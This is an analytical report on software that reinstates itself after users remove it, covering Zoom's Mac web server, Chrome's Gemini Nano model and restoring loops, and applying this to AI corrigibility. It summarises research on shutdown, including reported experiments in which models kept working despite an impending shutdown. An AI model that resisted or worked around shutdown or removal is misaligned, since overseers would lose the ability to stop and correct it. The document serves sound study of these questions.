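# Software that reinstates itself after users remove it, and what it shows about corrigibility

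## What it means to remove software and to correct a machine

Removal is a user's act of deleting, uninstalling or disabling software or one of its components. Most software stays removed, but some has come back without a new decision by the person who removed it. This is called reinstatement. Known cases include adware (programs that earn money by pushing advertisements at users), repair routines in the products of large, reputable companies and, more recently, AI components in desktop software.

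AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it and does nothing to undermine them. Both removal and correction matter for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as files, browsers and other programs. Developers intend agents to stop when told to, and to let people correct them and undo their work. This report examines whether the history of software that returns after removal gives any reason to doubt that agents will do so.

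### What an installation leaves on a computer

Installing a desktop program usually installs other components too. The visible program may come with a background helper, which runs unseen and does jobs such as syncing files or waiting for a call. On Windows, many helpers are services, which according to Microsoft can start when the computer boots and run with nobody logged on. There may also be an updater, a separate program that fetches new versions, and scheduled tasks, which the operating system uses to start a program at fixed intervals. Settings are stored in their own files or databases.

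Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases its Chrome browser, publishes the design of its updater. According to the design document, the operating system's scheduler starts the updater every hour by default. If five hours have passed since the updater last checked for new versions, it contacts a server and silently applies whatever updates the server lists. On Windows, the installer first sets up the updater, which then installs the browser. A single updater can manage several applications. If an administrator has installed it for the whole machine, it runs with the system's highest privileges and needs no further permission.

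Deleting the visible program may leave all of this in place. A Mac user typically drags an application to the Trash, which deletes the application's bundle of files but not anything it stored elsewhere. For that reason, Apple's *Delete or uninstall apps on Mac* recommends the vendor's uninstaller, where one exists, as the best way to remove login items (programs that start when the user logs in), extensions and other scattered data. Since macOS 13, developers have been able to keep helpers inside the bundle that the user deletes.

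What happens to the other parts depends on code, some of which the program's supplier chose to write. The Chromium user manual assumes that Mac users will delete the application, and the updater detects the loss "in a few hours". Once the updater has no applications left to manage, it uninstalls itself. On Windows, the application's uninstaller should notify the updater directly. In Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, each software package can include scripts that the system runs before and after removal, as the Debian developer Raphaël Hertzog explains.

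### Stopping, disabling, uninstalling and reversing

People use "getting rid of" a program to mean four different things. Stopping a program ends it while it is running. Disabling it keeps it from starting automatically. Uninstalling it deletes it from the disk. Reversing its effects undoes the changes it made. Any of these can succeed while the others fail. Stopping alone hardly counts as removal, because users aren't surprised when a program they quit opens again at the next login.

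The difference between stopping and disabling a service is clearest on Linux, where many systems manage background services with a tool called systemctl. According to its manual page, *systemctl(1)*, a service that an administrator has stopped may start again because another component can still trigger it; the tool prints a warning that lists the triggers. Disabling a service takes it off the list of services that start automatically but doesn't stop a copy that is already running. A service that one user has disabled may still start if it is enabled for all users of the machine. Masking, a stronger setting, blocks every kind of start, including manual ones. But the command that returns a service to its vendor's original version also removes the mask, so an administrator who only wanted to restore the default settings can undo a colleague's decision without noticing.

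Quitting an application on a Mac does not always stop the background tasks it started. From macOS 26, the system asks users whether these tasks may keep running after they quit the application, according to Apple's *Manage login items and background tasks on Mac*. An organisation that manages its employees' computers can approve the tasks in advance, and the employees then don't see the question.

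Uninstalling also comes in degrees. A March 2020 message on a Debian mailing list, *Re: question related to #953223*, quotes the package manual's distinction between "remove", which leaves a package's configuration files on the system, and "purge", which deletes those as well. The leftover files are convenient for anyone who reinstalls the program, but their presence does not mean the program has come back.

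Uninstallers mostly do not try to reverse what a program has done. Apple warns that deleting an application neither removes the documents a user made with it nor cancels a subscription. People who delete a word processor generally want to keep their documents. Leaving a program's effects in place is more troubling when it sends messages, spends money or edits other people's files, because those effects have already reached other people or systems by the time someone uninstalls it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an extreme case, in which an AI system has begun to put up a building when it is ordered to shut down. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, some part of it must stay active for hours or days. Stopping and reversing can therefore conflict, and an order that says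 only "shut down" does not specify which the person meant.

### Corrigibility

That 2015 paper, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and one at Oxford, introduced corrigibility as a technical term; Robert Miles had suggested the word the year before. The paper speaks of a system's "programmers". A commercial agent may answer to its developer, to the business that deploys it and to the person using it, and the usual word for any such party is principal: a person or organisation whose instructions a system should follow. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

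1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, and it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

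The demand for repair requires a machine to put back something missing, so self-repair does not in itself count against a system. Whether it is a problem depends on what the system repairs and whether the people in charge wanted that thing gone. The demand about new systems has a close parallel in desktop software. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines. If that software ignores the shutdown signal, switching off the agent leaves the machines running, much as deleting an application can leave its helper program running.

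The paper also presents a small mathematical model of an agent with a shutdown button, and adds that the agent must not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it. Otherwise an agent that scored well by being shut down might misbehave to get shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this requirement, since an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to stop it. He also makes the demand for shutdown depend on the circumstances, because the right response to a stop request may vary with them.

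Another difficulty is deciding how much of its job an agent should sacrifice to keep itself correctable. Soares and colleagues point out that it shouldn't put correctability above everything else, because it could then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down.

The shutdown button has also misled some readers about the scope of corrigibility. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI researchers write that they somewhat regret having framed the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They cared about building a system that keeps accepting corrections to its preferences, and shutdown was the simplest example. Removing software resembles shutdown, so any lessons from it about corrigibility apply mainly to the crudest form of correction.

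The 2015 definition is hard to apply to ordinary programs because an updater has no intentions and so does not attempt to deceive anyone. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) offers a variant, called shutdown instructability, that considers only behaviour and its consequences. It has three conditions. First, the agent must be obedient, meaning that a request to shut down is always followed by shutdown, written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is the human's request, S = 0 means that the system and any subagents it created have shut down, and "do" means that the equation must hold even when someone sets the request from outside. Second, the agent must ensure vigilance, meaning that the human, given what they know, requests shutdown whenever continuing has a worse expected result than stopping. Third, it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the human worse off,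 on average, than a neutral baseline. Without this third condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot that is rewarded in training for time spent in conversation and might respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window. An observer can check for that without knowing how the chatbot works internally, and the same check works on an updater. The drawback is a looser standard on manipulation, since an agent could satisfy their definition while manipulating people about matters other than shutdown, provided it did enough good at the same time. They also reported that no algorithm up to 2023 met all of the 2015 criteria.

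### The argument from precedent

The case for treating self-restoring software as a warning about AI agents can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Ordinary software has returned after users removed it.
2. This often needed no wish to resist, only code that restores a target state, meaning the list of components and settings that the code's authors wrote it to keep in place.
3. Commercial and engineering incentives favour such code.
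4. Developers build agents from similar code and under similar incentives, and train them to get past obstacles.

Therefore agents will tend to undo removal unless their designers make them respect it.

The argument doesn't assume that an agent cares about its own survival. It differs in this from the better-known theory, which Soares and colleagues share, that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off. It is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how closely agents resemble the software in the precedents.

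The claim that software has returned after removal is the easiest to establish, because one well-known case is enough. In 2019, for example, Zoom's video-calling program left a web server on Macs that could reinstall the program after the user had deleted it. A few cases among many thousands of programs would not show that the behaviour is common, and some may have other explanations. The user may have agreed to the reinstallation, an employer's IT department may have put the program back on a machine it was entitled to manage, or the user may have found only leftover files.

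Evidence of intent would weaken the claim that no wish to resist was needed. If internal documents showed that companies set out to defeat removal, or if the code disguised itself or changed tactics when users tried to delete it, the precedents would be evidence more of people's motives than of engineering habits. The Chromium manual gives an innocent example. It says that applications may periodically repeat the updater's installation to make the system more resilient, and that on a Mac it is normal to do so every time the application starts. The manual describes no step for distinguishing an updater lost to a disk fault from one the user deleted on purpose, so an application that follows the advice would presumably restore both.

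Chromium is also evidence against the premise about incentives. Its test plan includes automated tests that the updater uninstalls itself once all its applications are gone, or after it has been on a machine for a while without any application ever being installed, so someone thought a clean uninstall was worth engineering time. Apple, as the maker of the operating system, adds pressure in the same direction with its question about lingering background tasks. If many vendors behave like this without being forced to, the incentives are mixed, and the premise is reduced to roughly the claim that restoring code is easy and useful, while writing code that respects a removal takes extra work.

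The argument depends most on the premise about agents, which combines several claims that could each be wrong separately. An agent may run inside an ordinary program with an ordinary updater, but that similarity is in the code around the agent and doesn't show what the agent will do when someone tells it to stop. Soares and colleagues write that it is straightforward to make simple systems shut down at the press of a button. They think the problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. If they are right, we can learn little from decades of experience with updaters about whether a capable agent would accept correction or resist it.

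Ordinary software isn't trained to get past obstacles, so the precedents cannot support that part of the premise, which needs evidence from agents themselves. Thorstad reviews some of that evidence. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, several leading models kept working on a list of problems after learning that the next step would shut them down. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in a 2025 follow-up that the resistance disappeared in the three models they examined once the instructions explained how to comply. If that result holds for other tasks and newer models, models may have the tendency and still comply when clearly instructed, and the "unless" condition in the conclusion would be easy to meet.

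## What counts as software reinstating itself

Counting the cases in which removed software came back requires a definition of reinstatement. One clause of the law California passed against spyware in 2004 (software that monitors or interferes with a computer without its user's proper consent) describes reinstatement closely enough to be the basis for that definition. The clause also includes a requirement about deception, which a general definition has to drop.

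### The California clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1436* (2004) aims to protect consumers from spyware and malware "deceptively or surreptitiously installed on their computers". Section 22947.2(c) forbids anyone who is not an authorised user of a computer from frustrating a user's reasonable efforts to block or disable software by causing software that the user "has properly removed or disabled to automatically reinstall or reactivate". They break the law only if they act without authorisation, use "intentionally deceptive means", and know what they are doing or deliberately avoid knowing. The clause protects California residents who use the computer mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

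FindLaw's text for January 2025 has the same wording, and Arizona and Texas have near-identical clauses. The Arizona Legislature's *Prohibited activities; applicability* has "owner or operator" where California has "authorized user".

California's spyware law defines an authorised user as someone who owns the computer or has permission to use it from its owner or lessee (Justia, *Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act*, 2009). A company whose only permission comes from an end user licence agreement does not qualify. Without that exclusion, a vendor could have argued that its own licence made it one of the users who could authorise a program's return. An employer that owns its employees' laptops can authorise the return of a program that an employee has deleted. On a shared family computer, one person may lawfully bring back what another removed, because the clause requires only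 that "an" authorised user agree.

The law does not define "properly removed". If it meant removal by the vendor's prescribed method, a vendor could escape the law by prescribing none. It makes more sense to ask whether the user deliberately tried to remove or disable the software and succeeded, so that it was gone or no longer started. A file lost to a disk fault fails this test because nobody decided to delete it. A program that the user only quit also fails.

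Software returns automatically if it comes back without the user deciding to install it. The user may still have triggered the return, because code generally needs a trigger, and that is often something the user does, such as switching on the computer or clicking a link.

The timing of authorisation is harder. A user might accept a licence that lets the vendor restore missing components, delete one a year later and find it back the next day. The clause doesn't settle whether the old licence still counts as authorisation. In *California's Toothless Spyware Law*, Edelman described the licence of Claria, a company that distributed advertising software. It ran to 5,500 words and took 56 screens to read, but he still expected some courts to treat pressing "Yes" as assent. Consent given before the removal should not be enough when defining reinstatement, because the removal is the user's more recent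 decision.

### The deception requirement

California law recognises three intentionally deceptive means: a false statement about something material, a statement that omits or misrepresents material information, and a failure to give the user any notice of a download or installation. The falsehood, omission or lack of notice must be intentional, and in the last two cases it must also be meant to deceive the consumer.

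Much openly documented reinstatement therefore falls outside the law's scope. An application that periodically reinstalls its updater, as the Chromium manual suggests, might undo a user's deliberate deletion, but a prosecutor would struggle to show intent to deceive the user. A vendor that describes such behaviour on a support page has a similar defence, even if few customers have read it.

Before the governor signed the bill, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the World Privacy Forum objected in a joint letter, *Recommendation to Veto SB 1436, Spyware* (2004), that amendments from industry in August had removed meaningful protections. They argued that the law would be "virtually unenforceable" because intent is so hard to prove. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum added, in InternetNews' *Calif. Gov. Signs Anti-Spyware Bill*, that the bill set a higher standard for unfair and deceptive practices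 than the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did. Edelman complained that the law banned outrageous acts that were already illegal and missed the borderline practices of large companies. The February draft had required disclosures and even specified a minimum font size, but the revisions removed these requirements.

Still, the requirement to prove deception is useful because it is mainly what keeps a legitimate repair routine from violating California's reinstallation clause. Two neighbouring sections of the California law exempt security work, repair and authorised updates, but that exemption doesn't extend to section 22947.2, which contains the clause. Arizona's exemption covers its whole section, so a software provider there can rely on it even for a reinstallation, provided the work counts as repair, maintenance or an authorised update.

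Deception matters when a court has to decide whom to punish, but a deleted program that returns is back on the computer whether or not its vendor was honest about it. Without the parts of the statute that concern blame, reinstatement has four conditions:

1. A person entitled to decide what runs on a computer deliberately deleted, uninstalled or disabled a piece of software, and it was gone or no longer started.
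2. The same software, or a newer version of it, later became present or active on that computer again.
3. A program brought it back, and not a person who had set out to install it.
4. The person who removed it had not decided since then to have it back.

A vendor can meet all four in good faith, so the word "reinstatement" is not in itself an accusation.

### Zoom's web server

The clearest example is Zoom's video-calling program for the Mac. The fullest account is the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.* Zoom settled the allegations without admitting them, but its own statements from 2019 confirm several of the main facts.

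To protect users from malicious sites, Apple changed its Safari browser to ask for confirmation whenever a web page tried to open another application. Someone who clicked a link to a Zoom meeting now saw the question "Do you want to allow this page to open 'zoom.us'?" and had to choose "Allow" or "Cancel".

On 1 July 2018 Zoom released an update whose notes listed only "Minor bug fixes". It also installed a small web server called ZoomOpener, which ran in the background and answered requests from web pages open on the same computer. When a page asked to join a meeting, the server started Zoom directly, so Safari's confirmation prompt never appeared. Zoom then joined the meeting and turned on the camera, unless the user had changed the default video setting. According to The Register's *Anyone for unintended ChatRoulette?*, the page communicated with the server by loading an image from it.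 The size of the image encoded a status code, which got around the browser's limits on requests between sites.

The server could also reinstall Zoom. If a user deleted the application in the way Apple recommends, the server stayed on the Mac and kept running. When that user later clicked on a Zoom invitation or visited a website with an embedded Zoom meeting, the server downloaded the application again, installed it without asking and joined the meeting. Clicking on an invitation showed at most a wish to attend the meeting, which people could also do through a browser or by telephone, without reinstalling Zoom. A visitor to a page with an embedded meeting might not have known about the meeting.

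The server did not properly check that the software it downloaded came from a trusted source, so an attacker could have used it to run malicious code. Deleting Zoom did not remove this weakness. According to the FTC, more than 3.8 million consumers in the United States were affected.

Security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh reported the camera problem to Zoom on 26 March 2019 and gave the company 90 days before he would publish. According to his disclosure, quoted in *Zoom Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2019), Zoom took ten days to confirm the problem and held its first meeting about a fix on 11 June. On 24 June he found that Zoom had made only the quick fix he had proposed in his first report. He had turned down a payment from Zoom because it would have required him to keep quiet, and in early July he published his findings, including the reinstallation.

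Zoom at first defended the server. In *Response to Video-On Concern*, Farley (2019), the company's deputy head of information security, wrote that the server spared users an extra click before every meeting. He called it "a legitimate solution to a poor user experience problem" and said other video-conferencing companies did the same. He also disputed that Zoom had been slow, saying its security team had responded within ten minutes and judged the risk low. He defended the server's role in starting meetings but did not mention its role in reinstalling the application.

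Zoom changed its position within a day. On the morning of 9 July Farley added that Zoom had no easy way for Mac users to delete both the application and the server. He called this "an honest oversight" and promised an uninstaller by the weekend. About five hours later he announced that Zoom would stop using the server on Macs. An update available that afternoon removed the server and added an "Uninstall Zoom" command to the application's menu. The next day, in *Security Update and Our Ongoing Efforts*, Zoom's chief executive, Yuan (2019), wrote that the company had "misjudged the situation" and responded too slowly.

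### What Apple did

Zoom's update could not reach people who had deleted the Zoom application, because users received it through a prompt in the application. These people still needed the update because they still had the server.

On 10 July Apple therefore released its own update, which removed the server without any action by the user. Yuan wrote that Zoom had helped test the update and that it covered both people who had not updated Zoom and people who had already deleted it. Schneier describes the update more narrowly, as removing the server if the application was absent. Yuan's account is probably more reliable because Zoom helped test the update, and The Register (2019) likewise reported that Apple had set its built-in antivirus engine to remove the server whenever it was detected.

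Apple removed the Zoom server with the tool it normally uses to delete malware from Macs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2019) recalls no earlier case of Apple using such an update to delete another company's legitimate software. It also describes the removal as less dependable than the announcements implied. Apple's documentation said the tool acted after the next restart, and some users reported that they still had the server after installing the update. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Sending Out Another Silent Update To Fix the Webcam Flaw* (2019) reports that Apple sent out a second update on 16 July to deal with 11 applications that shared the flaw, including some from Zoom's partners.

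Some readers of Daring Fireball asked whether Apple was now doing what people had criticised Zoom for, by changing users' computers without their consent. The site answered that Mac users could switch off automatic security updates of this kind, although the setting was on by default and most people would never have touched it. Apple had also told the press what it was doing. Its removal of the server still does not count as a removal under the first condition, because Apple made the decision for most users. If Zoom had then put the server back, it would have defied Apple, but not necessarily anyone who had deliberately deleted the server.

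### What the FTC charged

The FTC announced a proposed settlement with Zoom in November 2020. Three of the five counts in its complaint concerned encryption and the storage of recordings. The other two concerned the web server, but neither treated reinstallation as an offence in itself.

One count alleged that Zoom had unfairly circumvented Safari's safeguard without adequate notice or consent and without providing comparable protection. To count as unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The server's persistence supported the claim that users could not reasonably avoid the injury, because Zoom had not told them the server would remain after they uninstalled the application. The last count alleged deception because Zoom's release notes mentioned bug fixes but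 not the server, its effect on Safari or its persistence after users deleted the application.

According to the FTC's announcement, the settlement required Zoom to set up a comprehensive security programme, review software updates for security flaws and ensure that updates would not hamper other companies' security features. It also barred Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions. None of its eleven parts, as the FTC (2020) summarised them, specifically forbids Zoom from reinstalling a program that a user has deleted.

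The commissioners split three to two. Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, defended the order as immediate and strong relief for consumers. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that Zoom paid nothing, admitted nothing and did not have to notify or compensate its customers. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who also dissented, thought the order failed to address Zoom's tendency to put ease of use ahead of privacy. The commissioners voted three to two again on 19 January 2021 to make the settlement final (FTC, 2021).

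Chopra also wrote that Zoom's conduct "might have also violated state laws", without naming any. California's reinstallation clause was an obvious candidate, because users had deleted the application by a recommended method and it came back automatically without their authorisation.

The deception element is less certain. The release notes did not mention the server. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out in its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), sent to the FTC days after the disclosure, that Zoom's privacy policy and terms of service did not mention it either. But a California prosecutor would also have had to prove that Zoom kept quiet in order to deceive its users, and the FTC did not allege that intent in its deception count. The only clause written for reinstatement might therefore not have covered even the clearest known case.

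### Hard cases

The four conditions are easy to apply to Zoom. Other cases are less tidy.

If Zoom's server had stayed on the Mac but never reinstalled anything, that would have been incomplete removal rather than reinstatement. The application would have stayed deleted, and the user would never have removed the server, so nothing would have come back. Incomplete removal can still do harm, as the flaw in the server's downloads shows. California deals with one form of it in a separate clause, which forbids intentionally misrepresenting that a user's action will uninstall software, knowing that it won't. If the user finds the leftover helper and disables it, and another program then switches it on again, that is reinstatement, because the helper itself was removed and came back.

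People also delete a single component of a program they want to keep, such as the AI model file that Google's Chrome browser downloads again after a user deletes it. This counts as reinstatement if the deletion was deliberate. One objection is that people who keep a program presumably want it to work, and the program cannot tell a deliberate deletion from damage. That may excuse the developers, but the program has still undone the user's decision. The objection is stronger when the program cannot run without the missing component, because a user who deletes it and then opens the program has arguably asked for it back. California's clause may not cover a model file, because the law defines software as a sequence of instructions in a programming language and a model file consists mostly of numbers.

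An update that resets a setting reinstates software only if the setting was keeping that software switched off. If a user disables a background assistant and the next update enables it, the update has reinstated the assistant, even though its files never left the disk. The word "reactivate" in the California clause fits this case. An update that restores the vendor's preferred home page overrides the user's choice but doesn't bring back any software. A separate California clause covers changes to home pages, search providers and bookmarks, and it also requires deception.

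Bundled software is harder to classify. A user might remove a browser toolbar and, months later, install an unrelated free program whose installer includes it. If the installer clearly offers the toolbar and the user accepts, the user has made a new decision, so the toolbar has not reinstated itself. If the installer offers a way to decline, but its distributor knows that declining will not stop the toolbar from being installed, all four conditions are met. California forbids that practice in a clause that does not mention intentionally deceptive means, which makes prosecution easier.

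The difficult case is the one Edelman described, in which the file-sharing program Kazaa came with Claria's software, explained only in a licence that few people would read to the end. A user who clicks through such a licence has chosen Kazaa without thinking about Claria. If that user had previously removed Claria's software, its return counts as reinstatement. We learn little from it about self-restoring code, however, because the installer would have put the same software on a computer that had never had it.

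Restoring a backup does not count as reinstatement when the user has chosen to return the whole computer to an earlier state, even if they have forgotten that the backup includes a program they later deleted. This resembles the Claria case, but here the user has asked for their own earlier selection of software, whereas someone else chooses what goes into a bundle. If the user asked only for documents and the backup tool also restored the deleted program, that would be reinstatement.

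Malware that returns after a clean-up meets all four conditions and is the kind of software the California law was mainly meant to stop. But it is weak evidence for the argument from precedent, because its developers typically want to defeat removal. Adware from companies that faced prosecution for making their programs hard to delete is weak evidence for the same reason.

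## How ordinary code restores what a user deleted

Unlike malware, ordinary software can return after being deleted without anyone intending to defeat the user. It usually returns because of a restoring loop, which is code that repeatedly compares a computer's actual state with a target state and puts back what is missing. Engineers write such loops mainly to repair faults. Google's Chrome browser and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, which both drew complaints in the spring of 2026, appear to override deletions in much the same way, although the evidence is better for Chrome.

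### The restoring loop

A basic restoring loop has five steps:

1. The code holds a target state, such as a list of files that ought to be on the disk.
2. It checks the actual state by looking for each of those files.
3. It works out which items on the list are missing.
4. It puts them back by copying or downloading them.
5. It waits, for a set time or until the program next starts, and returns to the second step.

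The third step computes M = T \ A, where T is the set of components in the target state and A is the set that the check finds, so M contains the missing components. Once a repair has worked, M is empty and the next pass changes nothing, so running the loop too often does little harm and developers don't have to predict when a repair will be necessary. Some programs use a cruder version that skips the check and rewrites every component each time.

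Service supervisors, which start and monitor background services, use the same idea to keep programs running. On many Linux systems the supervisor is systemd. An administrator can configure it to restart a service that fails, so a mail server that crashes at night is running again within seconds. If the administrator stops the service with systemd's control tool, systemctl, it stays stopped because the order came through systemd. But if the administrator kills the process abruptly another way, systemd treats this as a failure and, with that configuration, restarts the service.

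Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a cluster of machines, relies even more heavily on restoring loops. For example, an operator declares that three copies of an online shop's software should be running. If a machine breaks down and the copy on it stops, Kubernetes starts another elsewhere. It also starts a new copy if the operator deletes one by hand, because two copies are running and the declared number is still three. An operator who wants only two copies has to change the declared number, and one who wants none can delete the declaration.

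Kubernetes works from the current state of the cluster and does not need a complete history of how it got there. Its designers chose this because a control loop can crash or lose its network connection. If the loop only reacted to reports of failures, it would never repair a failure whose report it had missed. By comparing the current state with the desired one, it can catch up as soon as it is running again. The loop is reliable partly because it corrects any difference between the two, whatever the cause.

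Desktop software also applies the method to files. When a user opens a program from its shortcut, Windows Installer, Microsoft's standard installation service, can check for the program's key files and repair the installation if one is missing. The Chromium manual advises a cruder version, in which applications periodically repeat the updater's installation.

### Why deletion looks like damage

Suppose a text editor comes with a separate grammar helper, and a restoring loop runs whenever the editor starts. On one computer, a crash during an update destroys the helper's file. On another, the user dislikes the helper and deletes its file. On a third, the user turns the helper off in the editor's settings, which deletes the file and removes the helper from the list of things to restore.

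| What happened | Target state | Actual state | What the loop restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Editor, helper | Editor, helper | Nothing |
| A crash destroyed the helper | Editor, helper | Editor | Helper |
| The user deleted the helper | Editor, helper | Editor | Helper |
| The user turned the helper off in settings | Editor | Editor | Nothing |

The crash and the deletion leave the loop with identical inputs, so it does the same thing in both cases. Better comparison code would not help, because neither T nor A contains the reason for the gap. The information has to come from somewhere else, such as a changed target state or a stored note that the user removed the helper on purpose. A half-written file can suggest a crash, and a completely missing file can suggest that someone deleted it. But disk-cleaning tools also remove files completely, sometimes without the user knowing which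 ones.

The developers therefore have to decide which mistake they would rather make. A loop that always restores the component repairs crashes but overrides deletions, while one that never restores it leaves deletions in place but also leaves some users with a broken program. A developer may choose to restore without having thought about people who delete things on purpose. The example supports the second premise of the argument from precedent, that software can undo a removal without any wish to resist it. It doesn't show that real products do so for such innocent reasons, since a company may also profit from the component's return.

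### Chrome's AI model

Chrome can run a small language model called Gemini Nano on the user's computer. The model takes up about 4 GB and supports features such as a writing aid and scam detection. The fullest account of how it gets there is *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, which the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff published on his blog, That Privacy Guy, in the spring of 2026.

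On 23 April Hanff created a fresh Chrome profile, the folder in which the browser keeps one user's data, for an automated audit of 100 websites. His software loaded each page, waited five minutes and moved on to the next, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. During a clean-up on 29 April he found 4 GB of model files in the profile. He used macOS's own log of file changes to work out that Chrome had created a folder for the model, unpacked the files and moved them into place on the afternoon of 24 April, all within 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's records for the profile listed the same version of the model.

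The test shows that the download needs no action by a person, but a website could still have triggered it. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the first download starts when a page or application first calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions. Shortly after a new profile starts up, merely checking whether such a function is available can also start the download if scam detection is active. The audit took a new profile through many websites, so it could easily have loaded a page that made such a call. Hanff points instead to a background-download feature that Google had switched on for the profile. Both explanations may be partly right, and in either case Chrome downloaded the file without asking the user.

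Hanff's test did not cover deletion, so he relied on other people's reports, mostly from Windows users, for his statement that Chrome downloads the file again. One of his sources, Pureinfotech's *Stop Chrome from silently downloading Gemini Nano AI model on Windows 11*, warns that deleting or renaming the file is a temporary fix because Chrome restores it. The security company Bitdefender, also citing users' reports, warns that deletion may not be enough.

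Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* provides better evidence because its reporter tested a deletion. The reporter describes finding the file on a Mac and deleting the folder that contained it. The file came back several minutes later. It was not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop, and it appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. This single deletion shows that the file can return, but not how often it does or what triggers the new download.

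The file may have been easier to remove a year earlier. In June 2025, Fortmann-Roe asked on a Google discussion list how to remove it (*Removing the model*, 2025). One Google employee suggested deleting the folder, and another passed on a colleague's warning that this could leave the browser "in a weird state". Three weeks later, a user named Ethan said he had deleted the file and asked how to download it again. He was told to repeat the setup steps, so his file had apparently not come back by itself.

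By October 2025 the complaint had reversed. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, vvanglro hulk (2025) reported turning off the experimental settings for Gemini Nano and finding that Chrome still downloaded the model. Thomas Steiner, a Google engineer, replied that Chrome had recently begun to use the model for scam detection too, so it might download even for people who never visited a site with AI features. He knew of no way to switch scam detection off. His answer suggests that a component can become harder to remove without anyone deciding that it should, because as more parts of a program depend on it, more of them can trigger its return.

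Chrome may therefore download the model again when a web page or the scam detector next requests it, rather than run a single loop that looks for the model and replaces it. Either way, the person who deleted the file gets it back.

According to Google's documentation, Chrome itself deletes the model when free disk space falls below a threshold, when an organisation's policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met other eligibility criteria for 30 days. Afterwards, "Chrome does not automatically re-download the model"; an application has to request it again. This sentence covers only deletions by Chrome, and the page does not discuss users who delete the model by hand.

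Google replied to the complaints in early May with a statement, which Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) also carried. The company said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model provided security features without sending users' data to the cloud. In February, Google had begun introducing a setting that turns the model off and removes it. "Once disabled the model will no longer download or update," the company said.

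By August Google had also warned on its support pages that deleting the files by hand neither disables the AI features nor prevents future downloads, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). The off setting does both. The support page also lists conditions for a download, including an unmetered internet connection and about 20 GB of free disk space, which could explain some of the differences between users' experiences. Someone with 10 GB free who deletes the 4 GB model still has too little space for Chrome to download it again, while someone with 100 GB free has enough.

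### Whether deleting the file is a refusal

Google's reply suggests a reason not to call this reinstatement. Chrome has a setting for refusing the model, and a user who deletes the file without changing that setting has not clearly refused it. Similarly, an operator using Kubernetes who deletes one copy of a program but leaves the declared number of copies at three should expect a replacement.

The 2025 discussion on Google's list shows that people do delete the file for other reasons. Fortmann-Roe wanted to test how his product behaved for a user who did not yet have the model, which requires that Chrome can download it again. Ethan had changed his mind. Others presumably want the disk space for a while. Chrome's AI features also can't run without the model, so someone who deletes it but leaves the features on has given the browser conflicting instructions.

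Unlike Kubernetes operators, who wrote the declaration themselves and know where to change it, most Chrome users never chose the target state. In the spring of 2026, some of them could not change it in the settings. 9to5Google (2026) found the off setting on a Windows machine but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome, and Android Authority's reporter could not find it on a Mac either. For these users, deleting the file was the most obvious way to refuse it. The alternatives were experimental settings, tools meant for company administrators, or giving up Chrome.

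People could miss the setting even where it existed. Hanff wrote that only such technical measures or uninstalling Chrome would make a deletion last, but Engadget pointed out that he had overlooked the off setting. According to his own records, the feature that displays the setting was switched on in the test profile. Hanff was reading Chrome's internal records, so if he overlooked the setting, many ordinary users probably did too.

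In a later post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff replied that Google needed permission before the download, and that letting users opt out afterwards was not enough. He added that the setting had appeared only once the model was already on his disk. His evidence for that order is weaker than he suggests. It shows that one switch at Google controlled both the background download and the display of the setting, so the setting would have become available at about the time the download began. But users who haven't been told about the download have no reason to look for a setting then.

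Hanff thinks the download breaches the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent for storing information on a user's device unless a service the user has requested strictly needs it. Android Authority suggested that by installing Chrome, users had probably given it permission to download the files it needs. This dispute is about whether Chrome should have downloaded the model in the first place. It matters less for reinstatement, because consent given before the removal no longer counts.

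The objection is sound for a user who knew about the setting, left it on and deleted the file once, but it is much weaker for someone who had no such setting or has already deleted the file several times. A disk fault is unlikely to make the same file disappear shortly after each download, but code that keeps no history handles the fifth deletion like the first. As Hanff puts it, Chrome treats deletion as "a transient state to be corrected, not as a directive to be respected". The August warning shows that Google knew by then that manual deletions might not last, and had chosen to tell users so instead of having Chrome ask them what they meant.

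### Claude Desktop's browser files

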